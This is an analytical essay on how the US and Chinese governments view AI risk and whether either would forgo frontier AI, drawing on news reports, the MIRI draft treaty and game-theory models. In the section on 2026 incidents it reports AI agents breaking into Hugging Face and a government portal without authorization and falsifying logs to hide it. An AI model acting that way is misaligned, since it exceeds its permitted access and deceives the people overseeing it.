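# Would China and the United States each want the other to give up frontier AI? The evidence on how the two governments see AI risk

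## The question and the background it needs

China and the United States are the two leading developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. Several of their companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most cognitive tasks. Some also aim to build superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people at nearly all such tasks. Some researchers, and some of these companies' leaders, think this work could end in disaster. They have proposed slowing or stopping it, and every such proposal raises the question of what the other country would do.

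One common answer is that the rival would hold back too, once its leaders understood that advanced AI endangers whoever builds it. This answer could be wrong in two ways. A government might never see the danger, or it might see the danger and build anyway, because it fears the other side's lead more or doubts that the other side would keep its word.

Many people who worry about AI do not rely on the claim. Dario Amodei, who heads the US developer Anthropic, argued in September 2026 for slowing down, but said that democracies can slow only by as much as their companies lead China's, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. For that step of his argument, he assumes that Chinese developers keep going at full speed. The GovAI researcher Zilan Qian quotes the passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and asks how large a lead would ever be enough.

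Restraint here means any limit a state puts on itself, however small. Forgoing frontier AI means not building more capable systems, which goes much further than regulating them, testing them or keeping them out of weapons.

### Four attitudes that sound alike

An official in Washington who calls frontier AI a grave danger may think the United States should give it up whatever China does, that China should give it up while American companies carry on, or that both countries should give it up together. She may also want only better rules, with neither country giving it up. An official in Beijing could use the same words and mean any of the same things.

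The claim of mutual restraint holds only if both governments think, or could come to think, that both countries should give up frontier AI. Much of the evidence offered for it fits equally well with each government thinking that only the other should. A government can hold that view without giving up anything itself, even if its fear of AI is real. For example, export controls, the legal limits on selling AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, slow only one side. A speech supporting them may stress the dangers of advanced AI without implying that anyone in the speaker's own country should stop developing it.

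Attitudes can also come in sequence, as in "they should, and later perhaps we should". People in Washington told Qian that the US should tighten export controls and act against distillation (training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model) so that it could get further ahead and then feel comfortable slowing down. When Qian asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Without a defined lead at which the US would slow down, this position is hard to distinguish from "they should" alone.

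### Misuse, loss of control and the incidents of 2026

The dangers fall into two broad kinds, misuse and loss of control. In misuse, a person directs an AI system to do harm, such as helping to break into a power grid or design a biological weapon. In loss of control, an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop or reverse. Loss of control carries more weight in arguments for mutual restraint because it could begin in a country's own laboratory, whereas the culprit in misuse may well be the rival.

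Events in the summer of 2026 made loss of control less hypothetical. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including that portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. These cases fall short of the strict definition of loss of control, since OpenAI moved to contain the Hugging Face agents once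 it discovered them. But the agents did reach real systems without authorization, and both governments are now aware of such events.

The country affected may not be able to tell the two kinds of danger apart. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack.

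### A ladder of restraint

"Restraint" covers measures so different in cost that agreement on one tells us little about the next. From the least demanding to the most:

1. Exchanging incident reports. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for a notification would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such things.
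2. Limits on military use. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then US president, affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
3. Testing before release. Under a voluntary White House framework, officials review certain closed frontier models (those whose developers keep the underlying parameters private) for cyber risk. The framework reportedly leaves out open-source models so far, The Next Web notes.
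4. A slower pace. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all backed some form of slowdown. Neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems willing to take that path, in the judgment of El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article.
5. A halt. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support.

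Only a halt amounts to giving up frontier AI, though a slower pace goes part of the way. A state set on winning can accept any lesser measure without weakening its position much. It might even welcome an incident channel, because being able to contact its rival makes the race less frightening. So signing an incident agreement is weak evidence that a government would sign anything more demanding. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, welcomes the talks but told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

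### Three readings of the danger

Most of what officials in either country might believe about AI risk fits one of three readings. On the *shared danger* reading, frontier AI threatens everyone, whoever builds it. On the *danger in the rival's hands* reading, it is a threat mainly if the other state leads in it. On the *manageable risk* reading, its risks are serious, but rules and oversight can contain them while development continues. Each reading should lead a government to act in observably different ways.

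| Reading | What the government would say | What it would sign | What it would fund | What it would forbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared danger | Our own systems endanger us, even if we lead | Limits that bind both sides, with ways to check them | Safety research and verification, ahead of capability | Work by its own companies beyond a set level |
| Danger in the rival's hands | They must not get there first | Pacts with allies, little that binds itself | Its own frontier developers and military AI | Sales of chips and access to models for the rival |
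| Manageable risk | AI must be safe, responsible and beneficial | Incident channels, testing standards, statements of principle | Development and oversight side by side | Particular harmful uses and unsafe products |

Real statements rarely fit one row. AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) reports that Chen Xu, a Chinese diplomat who chaired the 2026 senior officials' meeting of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, said its members were focused on the safe deployment and responsible application of AI. This wording fits a view of AI risk as manageable, because it assumes that deployment will go ahead. But Chen was speaking for a forum centered on trade, and someone who privately feared far worse might have used the same words.

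The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June 2026 that frontier AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away. Officials told the news site Axios that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models was part of the reason for the urgency (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026). This suggests that the officials see danger in a rival having such AI. But the same article names an American model, Anthropic's Mythos, as the most dangerous in the world for cyberattacks, and Japan is a US ally, so the evidence belongs somewhere between two rows.

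The last column of the table separates the readings best. Most governments will sign a statement of principle because it requires little of them. A ban on a government's own companies requires a large sacrifice, and only shared danger gives a strong reason for one that covers capability itself. A ban on the other side's products is much weaker evidence that a government sees such a danger. El Financiero raises the possibility that the Trump administration might prohibit Chinese AI models, but such a ban could follow from fear of China's lead or from ordinary commercial protection.

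### Who builds frontier AI, and how far apart the two countries are

Companies, not governments, build these systems. The main US developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). The American companies mostly keep their best models closed, while Chinese developers have released many of theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Openness has benefits, but *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that a developer cannot withdraw such a model after release and that users can remove its safeguards.

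Recent estimates mostly put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones. A six-month lag means the best Chinese model performs about as well as the best US model did six months earlier. The most direct comparison is an index from the research institute Epoch AI that combines many tests. Since 2023, the top-scoring model on that index has always been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The comparison only includes models up to December 2025.

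More recently, in May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This is a rough proxy for the gap between China and the United States, because several of the strongest open-weight models on Epoch's list are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed, including some of Alibaba's.

Government testers have reported both longer and similar lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results implied about two months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek selected the ones it reported, while CAISI committed to its list beforehand and included some that are not public. On CAISI's scale, the leading US model, GPT-5.5, scored 1260 and DeepSeek's scored 800, which means GPT-5.5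 had more than ten times better odds of solving a given task. Because CAISI belongs to one of the two rival governments, an outside check is useful. AISI published a partial one in July, covering only cyber tasks. It estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, and cautioned against extending the result to other abilities.

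The gap looks wider in later cyber results. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models. By October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

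Press reports give a much smaller number, but it measures a difference in test performance and does not convert into months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3 percent, and Caixin Global (2026) cites 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) traces the 3 percent to a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of a single benchmark, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models there were Chinese. It is also unclear whether the gap will shrink or grow. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that tighter rules on renting chips abroad, together with new defenses against distillation, could stretch the lag to nine months.

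The size of the gap bears on the claim because either government could treat it as a reason for or against talks. Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the US lead gives him room to approve talks. But VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

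### Why a government's beliefs are hard to observe

Official statements about AI can serve a government's interests in a rivalry as well as report its beliefs. A government benefits from stressing the danger if it wants its rival to slow down, and from playing it down if it wants to attract investment or reassure its public. Leaders may believe what they say in either case, but their statements alone cannot show whether they do.

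Governments also describe the same meeting differently. After the September 2026 summit, each side published its own summary, or readout, of what had been agreed. The Chinese foreign ministry referred to a "China-US AI Dialogue". The White House described similar outcomes but wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", and said the leaders had agreed to use that wording, as The Straits Times reports. The Trump administration uses the phrase for advanced AI in general, so the American readout is not evidence that Xi agreed to discuss machines far beyond human ability.

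Each government is also made up of many agencies with different jobs. In *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의*, 최, the Beijing correspondent of the Korean agency Newspim, reports that the two governments had planned to start formal AI negotiations after a summit in May but disagreed over scope and timing. The first AI dialogue instead took place within trade talks in New York between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Economic officials therefore spoke first for both countries, and what they said may not match what either country's generals or intelligence analysts think.

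Even one official's statements can support different readings. According to 최, Bessent accused China in September of distilling American models. The Straits Times reports that in November he looked forward to exchanging best practices with China on testing advanced models before release. The accusation fits the view that AI is dangerous in a rival's hands, and the offer fits the view that its risks are manageable. He may well have meant both.

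## The argument that a rival would see the danger and hold back

People who make this argument predict that a government would hold back for its own sake if its leaders came to believe that nobody can control a sufficiently advanced AI system, because building one would then endanger the builder as much as anyone else. Few of them think that either government wants to stop building frontier AI today.

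### Four versions

The version that needs the least diplomacy comes from the MIT physicist Max Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*. He was responding to what Amodei calls the "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies builds powerful AI quickly, keeps chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries, and gains so much military superiority that they eventually give up competing. Tegmark calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race, because he thinks AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it, in which case both sides lose as soon as either one builds it.

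In his view, each government should therefore ban uncontrollable AGI at home, whatever the other does. It would treat AGI like an unapproved drug, but because the potential harm is so large, the rules would cover development as well as sale. To go ahead, a company would have to give quantitative guarantees of safety, as makers of jet engines do. Both countries could still develop "tool AI", his term for controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. Once each had imposed its own ban, they would share an interest in making everyone else comply.

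Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hold a more extreme view of the danger. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die (quoted in The Decoder, *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*). Their online supplement, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, answers, "Not if they understand the threat." Their argument doesn't require every leader to be convinced. If the major powers believed that their survival depended on nobody building superintelligence, they could threaten any country that tried, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this may mean using military force.

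MIRI's Technical Governance Team turned this position into a draft agreement between the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades. A less detailed proposal, *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, asks Trump and Xi to agree that nobody may develop unsafe AI, partly because each country might otherwise sabotage the other's projects.

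Almost nobody wants the United States to pause alone, according to the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), though critics often describe pause proposals that way. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, he mocks this with an imaginary debate in which a supporter keeps proposing a pause that binds both countries and the opponent keeps replying that a unilateral pause would hand victory to China. Alexander quotes three sources to support his claim. PauseAI, which he calls the biggest activist group in the area, wants an international treaty that China signs too. Yudkowsky's book says the goal is for enough major powers to express willingness to stop that no country falls behind by agreeing. David Krueger, the keynote speaker at recent protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world.

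These three quotations come from prominent advocates, though they are not a systematic survey. Tegmark is a partial exception because he thinks each country should ban uncontrollable AGI without waiting for a deal. If he is right, Washington can act without knowing what Beijing will do. The others' proposals require Beijing's agreement and a way to verify that it complies.

### What the MIRI draft would require

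The draft limits AI training by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform (FLOP). Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so its developer could not legally train it again. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about 30 models had already used more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. People could keep using existing models.

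Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it into a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues consider the ban necessary because better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, after five years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁴ FLOP using less than half a percent of the computation.

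An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern by unanimous consent. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored training run on site. Either country could demand an inspection of a suspicious facility at short notice, and either could leave the agreement after giving 12 months' warning. If a country or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, in an emergency, attack the facilities.

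The design assumes very little trust. Scher and colleagues expect each government to suspect the other of hiding chips, so both countries would use their own intelligence services to check. An earlier version, in Scher's *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), gave more of the checking to a new international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

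The drafters concede that the agreement would give up America's lead, forgo some benefits of AI and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They also say the political will for it does not exist. MIRI therefore suggests reaching it in stages. The two countries would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and start tracking chips at home. Next they would open channels between senior officials and give notice of major training runs. They would test inspections together and negotiate limits only after that. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps.

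### The premises

Between them, these authors rely on six claims.

1. **The danger is real.** Everyone here relies on this, but they disagree about its size. Yudkowsky and Soares treat death as the certain result of building superintelligence with current methods, and Tegmark thinks loss of control likely. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt. Evidence for the premise would include AI systems that resist correction or escape containment, especially when their developers were trying to prevent it. A method that reliably controlled systems more capable than their overseers would count heavily against it.

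2. **Leaders can come to believe it.** Yudkowsky and Soares say the argument is not that hard to follow. Tegmark says leaders have not accepted it so far because of a well-funded disinformation campaign, which he compares to the tobacco industry's. This premise matters because, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, point out, governments act on the danger they perceive and not on the actual one. The best evidence would be a leader telling his own officials, in private, that their country's own AI projects could escape control. A speech to foreigners is weaker evidence.

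3. **They believe it before the decisive step.** Scher compares AI development to driving toward a cliff in fog: nobody knows where the edge is, so the driver should brake early. Alexander would prepare a framework now, so that the two governments could use it after a frightening incident, and MIRI likewise lists a crisis or near miss among the events that might prompt action. But an incident alarming enough to persuade both governments might come too late to stop, as one commenter on Tegmark's essay warned. The evidence to look for is how fast each government changes policy after smaller failures.

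4. **They rank survival above advantage.** Yudkowsky and Soares point out that North Korea built nuclear weapons but has not used them against its enemies, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war. This supports less than it seems to. North Korea did build the weapons, and with superintelligence the authors think building alone is fatal. Better evidence would be a government giving up a technological lead because it feared its own technology.

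5. **They expect the other side to reason alike.** A mutual halt depends on this, though inspections can make up for some of the doubt. Tegmark's version mostly avoids it, because a leader who thought AGI would destroy his own government would have no reason to build it, whatever he thought of his rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) offers a little encouragement, in that only Washington appears so far to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. Its warning is that such talk could provoke Beijing into joining. Internal plans would be the most useful evidence here, if they showed that officials in one capital thought the other could be persuaded.

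6. **Compliance can be checked.** Anyone who wants a binding deal needs this. Large data centers are hard to hide, since one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home and a big facility holds tens of thousands. Scher estimates that about three factories make all the logic dies, the parts of advanced AI chips that do the computing. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who wants a US–China deal, proposes relying on this concentration: about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centers that governments could declare to each other, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Scher is less confident about finding small data centers, and calls the ban on research one of the weak points of the plan. Trial inspections that caught deliberate cheating would be good evidence.

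Taken together, the first and fourth premises weaken the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that if AI had a 95 percent chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, some state might be reckless enough to try. They think those odds are badly wrong. But Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10 percent, which is much closer to 5 percent than to certainty. They say 10 percent *should* be enough to make governments act. That is reasonable as a judgment about policy, but it is a poor prediction of how governments will behave. The argument probably works as a forecast only if leaders become more pessimistic than many of the experts who would be advising them.

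### Objections and replies

A leader could understand the danger and still take the risk. One commenter on *The Hopium Wars* wrote that some American and Chinese leaders may prefer risking uncontrollable AGI to letting the other side take over, and that either country could enforce safety standards on consumer products while pursuing AGI in secret. Another commenter thought that people like Amodei may consider permanent authoritarian rule much more likely than extinction.

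Tegmark replied that building AGI without a convincing way to control it would still be crazy. Both countries could instead keep improving controllable AI, with nuclear deterrence protecting them from conquest, as it does now. This works if controllable AI is nearly as useful as the uncontrollable kind and the rival is also content with it. But a leader who is sure that the rival will build AGI anyway expects disaster whether or not he holds back, and may prefer to build it too, so that his own side has some chance of staying in control.

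A leader may also trust his own engineers to contain a dangerous system. This objection is more damaging, because a government could then believe every warning about AI but apply it only to the other country. Another of Tegmark's commenters suggested that officials who think their laboratory can safely contain such a system will want one to study, if only to learn what their enemies might soon have. The more dangerous they think it is, the more they will spend to get it first, unless someone also persuades them that it would escape.

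Tegmark challenges anyone who claims to have a plan for controlling AGI to publish it. He argues that companies that say they are keeping their plans secret must be lying, since even a company that lost the race would want the winner's system to be safe. Several commenters linked to plans in reply, and one thought those who expect to control superhuman AI "may very well be right". Even a plan that would fail matters for a forecast if officials believe it would work. The Hugging Face break-in should have made such plans harder to believe, because it began in a safety exercise at OpenAI, a leading American developer. But officials in Beijing could conclude that OpenAI was careless and that a Chinese laboratory would do better.

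Warnings may also fail to reach China's top leaders. In a one-party state, officials who gain from growth and prestige have reasons to play down the risks of a successful local company. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some local governments under-reported emissions until Beijing sent its own inspectors. The central government did eventually find out and act, however, so it might also learn of AI risks that local officials play down.

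Scientists with official standing might also persuade Beijing to hold back. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that the leaders of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries, include Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng, who have both warned of existential risks. But in the statements MIRI collected, the scientists talk about extinction, while Xi and other officials talk about preventing loss of control through laws, monitoring and global governance. None of the quoted officials proposes giving up frontier AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges that Beijing supports CnAISDA mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions, and that promoting innovation remains the more immediate priority. So these scientists may have access to officials without influencing their decisions.

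If Tegmark is right about the disinformation campaign, American companies have already kept the US government from understanding the danger. One of his commenters doubted that understanding it would matter much, and expected Trump to follow whoever paid him most and was most loyal.

China's statements about AI risk are harder to interpret because it is behind the United States. Beijing would have reason to praise restraint even if it felt no fear, because a pause would stop a rival it has not caught. Alexander's supporter sees China's position as an advantage, because the Chinese are losing the race and so have a stronger incentive to pause. But being behind can also tempt a country to cheat. In some cases that Roussel and colleagues model, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

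Supporters of an agreement can reply that if inspectors can confirm that Chinese developers have stopped, it matters little whether they stopped out of fear of AI or strategic calculation. This is a good reply as long as China stays behind or the inspections work. A country that joined only because it was losing might leave once it thought it could win. The MIRI draft obliges a departing member to help ensure that it does not keep the means to build superintelligence, but a government that has decided to race has little reason to help.

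Finally, warnings from a rival's companies may look like a trick. Amodei has warned of catastrophe, but he has also advocated a strategy meant to leave America's adversaries unable to compete. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that his calls for caution are an attempt to protect the American lead. Americans can be just as suspicious of Chinese officials' calls for global rules.

Tegmark says that readers who think company leaders exaggerate the danger to impress investors can listen instead to academics and to whistleblowers who have put their own stock options at risk. Similarly, Beijing would probably find warnings from Chinese scientists the most credible. Yi Zeng signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, and Yao has said that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. A Chinese official would have no reason to suspect a foreign trick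 in these warnings, but would still have to believe that the danger applies to Chinese systems.

### What would refute the argument

All of these authors claim that leaders would stop if they understood the danger. Both governments are still building frontier AI, but this doesn't refute the claim, because their leaders may not yet understand the danger. Scher and colleagues themselves say that, as of mid-2025, neither government was concerned enough to agree to a halt.

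The claim that a rival would hold back if its leaders understood the danger can become impossible to test. Yudkowsky and Soares write that people who expect a nation to break the treaty are imagining leaders who don't understand the threat. If supporters say this about every government that keeps building, no government's behavior could count against the claim. A fair test has to establish what leaders believe without looking at whether they stop. Useful evidence would include their private assessments, their orders to their own laboratories, and their reactions to accidents at home.

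A commenter called Akash asked Tegmark what would make him give up on cooperation. Akash described a world in which governments have become very concerned about AGI, but strong evidence shows that at least one major power is refusing to cooperate. Tegmark answered that both countries would abstain out of self-interest, without needing an agreement. He did not say what evidence would change his mind.

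A government that built AGI while believing it would be uncontrollable would refute his version of the argument. Refuting the claim that both governments would agree to halt takes more evidence, because a government that feared its own systems might still refuse a deal only because it distrusted its rival. It would have to refuse a deal whose terms it could check, while believing that its own systems endangered it. The argument would gain a lot of support if either government stopped its own leading developer at a real sacrifice, citing a danger from that developer's work.

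No government has yet clearly met either test, but some company leaders have come close to the first. Amodei has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has called AI a fundamental risk to civilization and indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. All three continued to build AI despite these concerns. Scher and colleagues see this as a collective action problem, and a government could solve it for the companies under its control. But no higher authority could solve it for Washington and Beijing, and a president who shared Musk's fears might continue for the same reason he does.

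## Game models of two states deciding whether to build

A leader who fears AI may still be acting sensibly if he builds it, depending on how the danger compares with what he stands to gain and on what he expects the other country to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to work out how dangerous he would have to think AI is before he would decide not to build it.

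Most of the debate concerns two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by building whether or not the other does, though both would prefer neither building to both building. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, trust dilemma or coordination game, each state prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will, and to build otherwise. In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty has to make cheating worse for each state than complying, whereas in an assurance game each side mainly needs to know that the other is complying.

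### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented to show the reasoning. Two states each decide whether to build frontier AI or hold back. If both hold back, nothing changes and each gets 0. If only one builds and keeps control of its AI, it gets 10 and the other gets −8. If both build, each has an equal chance of finishing first, so each expects 1, halfway between 10 and −8. But if either state builds, there is a probability p of a catastrophe worth −100 to each.

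Under these assumptions, a state that builds alone gets 10 with probability 1 − p and −100 with probability p, for an average of 10 − 110p. A state that doesn't build while its rival does averages −8 − 92p. If both build, each averages 1 − 101p.

| p | Both hold | Build alone | Hold while the rival builds | Both build | Confidence in the rival needed to hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | −8 | 1 | No confidence is enough |
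| 5% | 0 | 4.5 | −12.6 | −4.1 | No confidence is enough |
| 10% | 0 | −1 | −17.2 | −9.1 | 89% |
| 20% | 0 | −12 | −26.4 | −19.2 | 37.5% |
| 50% | 0 | −45 | −54 | −49.5 | 9% |

If the rival holds, building beats holding only when 10 − 110p is more than 0, which means p is below 1/11, or about 9.1 percent. If the rival builds, building beats holding by 9 − 9p, which is positive at every p below 1. The −100 cancels out because the rival's building creates the same risk whether or not the other state holds back.

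One more comparison completes the picture. Both states prefer that both build, rather than that neither does, when 1 − 101p is more than 0, which means p below about 1 percent. So there are three ranges:

- Below about 1 percent, both states build and neither regrets it.
- From about 1 to 9.1 percent, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each builds, though both would be better off if neither did.
- Above 9.1 percent, they are in an assurance game. Each would rather hold if the other holds, but would still build against a builder.

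In the third range, the more danger a state sees, the less confident it needs to be that its rival will hold. If r is the probability that the rival holds, holding is better when r(110p − 10) is greater than (1 − r)(9 − 9p). The left side is the expected loss from building when the rival would have held, and the right side is the expected loss from holding when the rival builds. At p = 10 percent, just past the threshold, r must exceed about 0.89. At 20 percent it must exceed 0.375, and at 50 percent only 0.09.

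Now suppose the two states disagree about p. One believes it is 20 percent and the other believes it is 5 percent. The second state builds whether or not the first does, since building has the higher payoff either way in the 5 percent row. If the first state knows this, it builds too, because −19.2 is better than −26.4. Both build, even though each state's own estimate implies that both would be better off if neither did. In this example, convincing only one government of the danger does not stop either from building. The less worried state would still gain from a treaty that reliably bound both, since it would get 0 instead of −4.1, but it would cheat if it could.

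The example resembles a model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong. The post also gives the general rule behind the 9.1 percent threshold, which depends on how bad catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes an assurance game when the chance of catastrophe is above 10 percent. The threshold is 1 percent if catastrophe is 99 times as bad, and 50 percent if the two are equal. How bad it would be to *lose* to the rival does not affect the threshold.

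The payoff for losing does, however, affect how much a state must trust its rival before it holds back. If defeat were as bad as catastrophe, at −100 instead of −8, the threshold would stay at 9.1 percent, but a state that put p at 20 percent would need to be 79 percent confident that its rival would not build, up from 37.5 percent. A government could therefore share every fear about AI and still build, because it feared losing to the other government too much to risk holding back.

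### Why wanting the rival to stop reveals so little

In the example, at every p below 1, each state wants the other to hold. A state that is building gains 9 − 9p if its rival holds, because its payoff rises from 1 − 101p to 10 − 110p. A state that is holding gains 8 + 92p. Even if AI is perfectly safe (p = 0), the gains are 9 and 8.

A government's wish that its rival would stop is therefore not evidence of how dangerous that government thinks AI is, and neither are actions that serve this wish, such as export controls.

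An offer to halt together is stronger evidence that a state fears AI, but how strong depends on the state's chance of winning. In the example, a state with an even chance of winning prefers a mutual halt to a mutual race once p passes about 1 percent. A state with a 70 percent chance expects 4.6 from a perfectly safe race and prefers a mutual halt only if p is above about 4.4 percent. If a state's chance is below about 44 percent, its expected payoff is negative even in a perfectly safe race, so it would welcome a mutual halt even if it had no fear of AI.

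Most estimates put Chinese developers some months behind, so the same offer would be stronger evidence of fear if it came from Washington than if it came from Beijing. A state's decision not to build when it could have built alone would be even stronger evidence. In the example, a state would make that choice only if p were above 9.1 percent.

### If a race is more dangerous than a single project

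The example assumes that two builders run the same risk as one, but competition may push each side to skip precautions, and a second dangerous system may cause a disaster that the first did not. Suppose that a race raises the risk of catastrophe by half, so that a 10 percent risk with one builder becomes 15 percent with two.

Building alone still stops being attractive when p, the risk from a single builder, reaches 9.1 percent. But if both build, each state's average payoff is now 1 − 151.5p, which is worse than standing aside once p exceeds 15.1 percent. Between 9.1 and 15.1 percent the states are in an assurance game, and above 15.1 percent each holds whatever the other does.

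The two states that disagreed now behave differently. The state that puts the risk at 20 percent gives way. It holds even though it knows the other will build, because building too would lower its payoff from −26.4 to −29.3. The state that puts the risk at 5 percent builds alone, running a risk that its rival considers appalling. If a race doubles the risk, the assurance game disappears, and both states hold when the risk is above 9.1 percent.

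Tegmark claims that each country would ban uncontrollable AGI for its own sake, without a deal. In the original example, this is false at any p below 1, because a country that abstains still suffers if its rival causes a catastrophe. When the example includes the extra risk from racing, the claim is true once p is high enough. So his argument holds only if the danger is large and a second project adds substantially to the danger from the first.

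*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* mostly rules this out by assuming that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one. Its author told a commenter that if a loser's AI could also cause catastrophe, pausing would be the only stable outcome across the upper part of the range. The two governments could easily disagree about which assumption is right, since that is a technical question about AI.

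A state still wants its rival to stop at every p, so that wish remains just as uninformative. A builder's gain from the rival's stopping now grows with fear (9 + 41.5p), whereas before it shrank, but outsiders can rarely measure how strongly a government wants something.

### How much danger the published models require

The closest formal study is *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, a US research organization. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace of development and a faster one with less attention to risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and gets a payoff of A, while the other adopts the technology later and gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c. If only one accelerates, the other finishes first with probability x, which is below one half.

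The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game if it is smaller. In other words, a country accelerates whatever the other does if the gain from improving its odds is greater than the shared cost. If the gap between first and second is 18, as in the worked example, and x is 20 percent, the game changes type at c = 5.4, which is equivalent to a 5.4 percent chance of losing 100.

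Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Each can threaten to accelerate forever if the other accelerates once, and this threat can keep both at the baseline. It works best when AGI seems far away and a cautious pace brings decent returns in the meantime. When AGI could arrive in the next round, there may be no later round in which to punish a country that accelerates. This is a problem for supporters of a halt, because the people who consider one urgent tend to think AGI is close.

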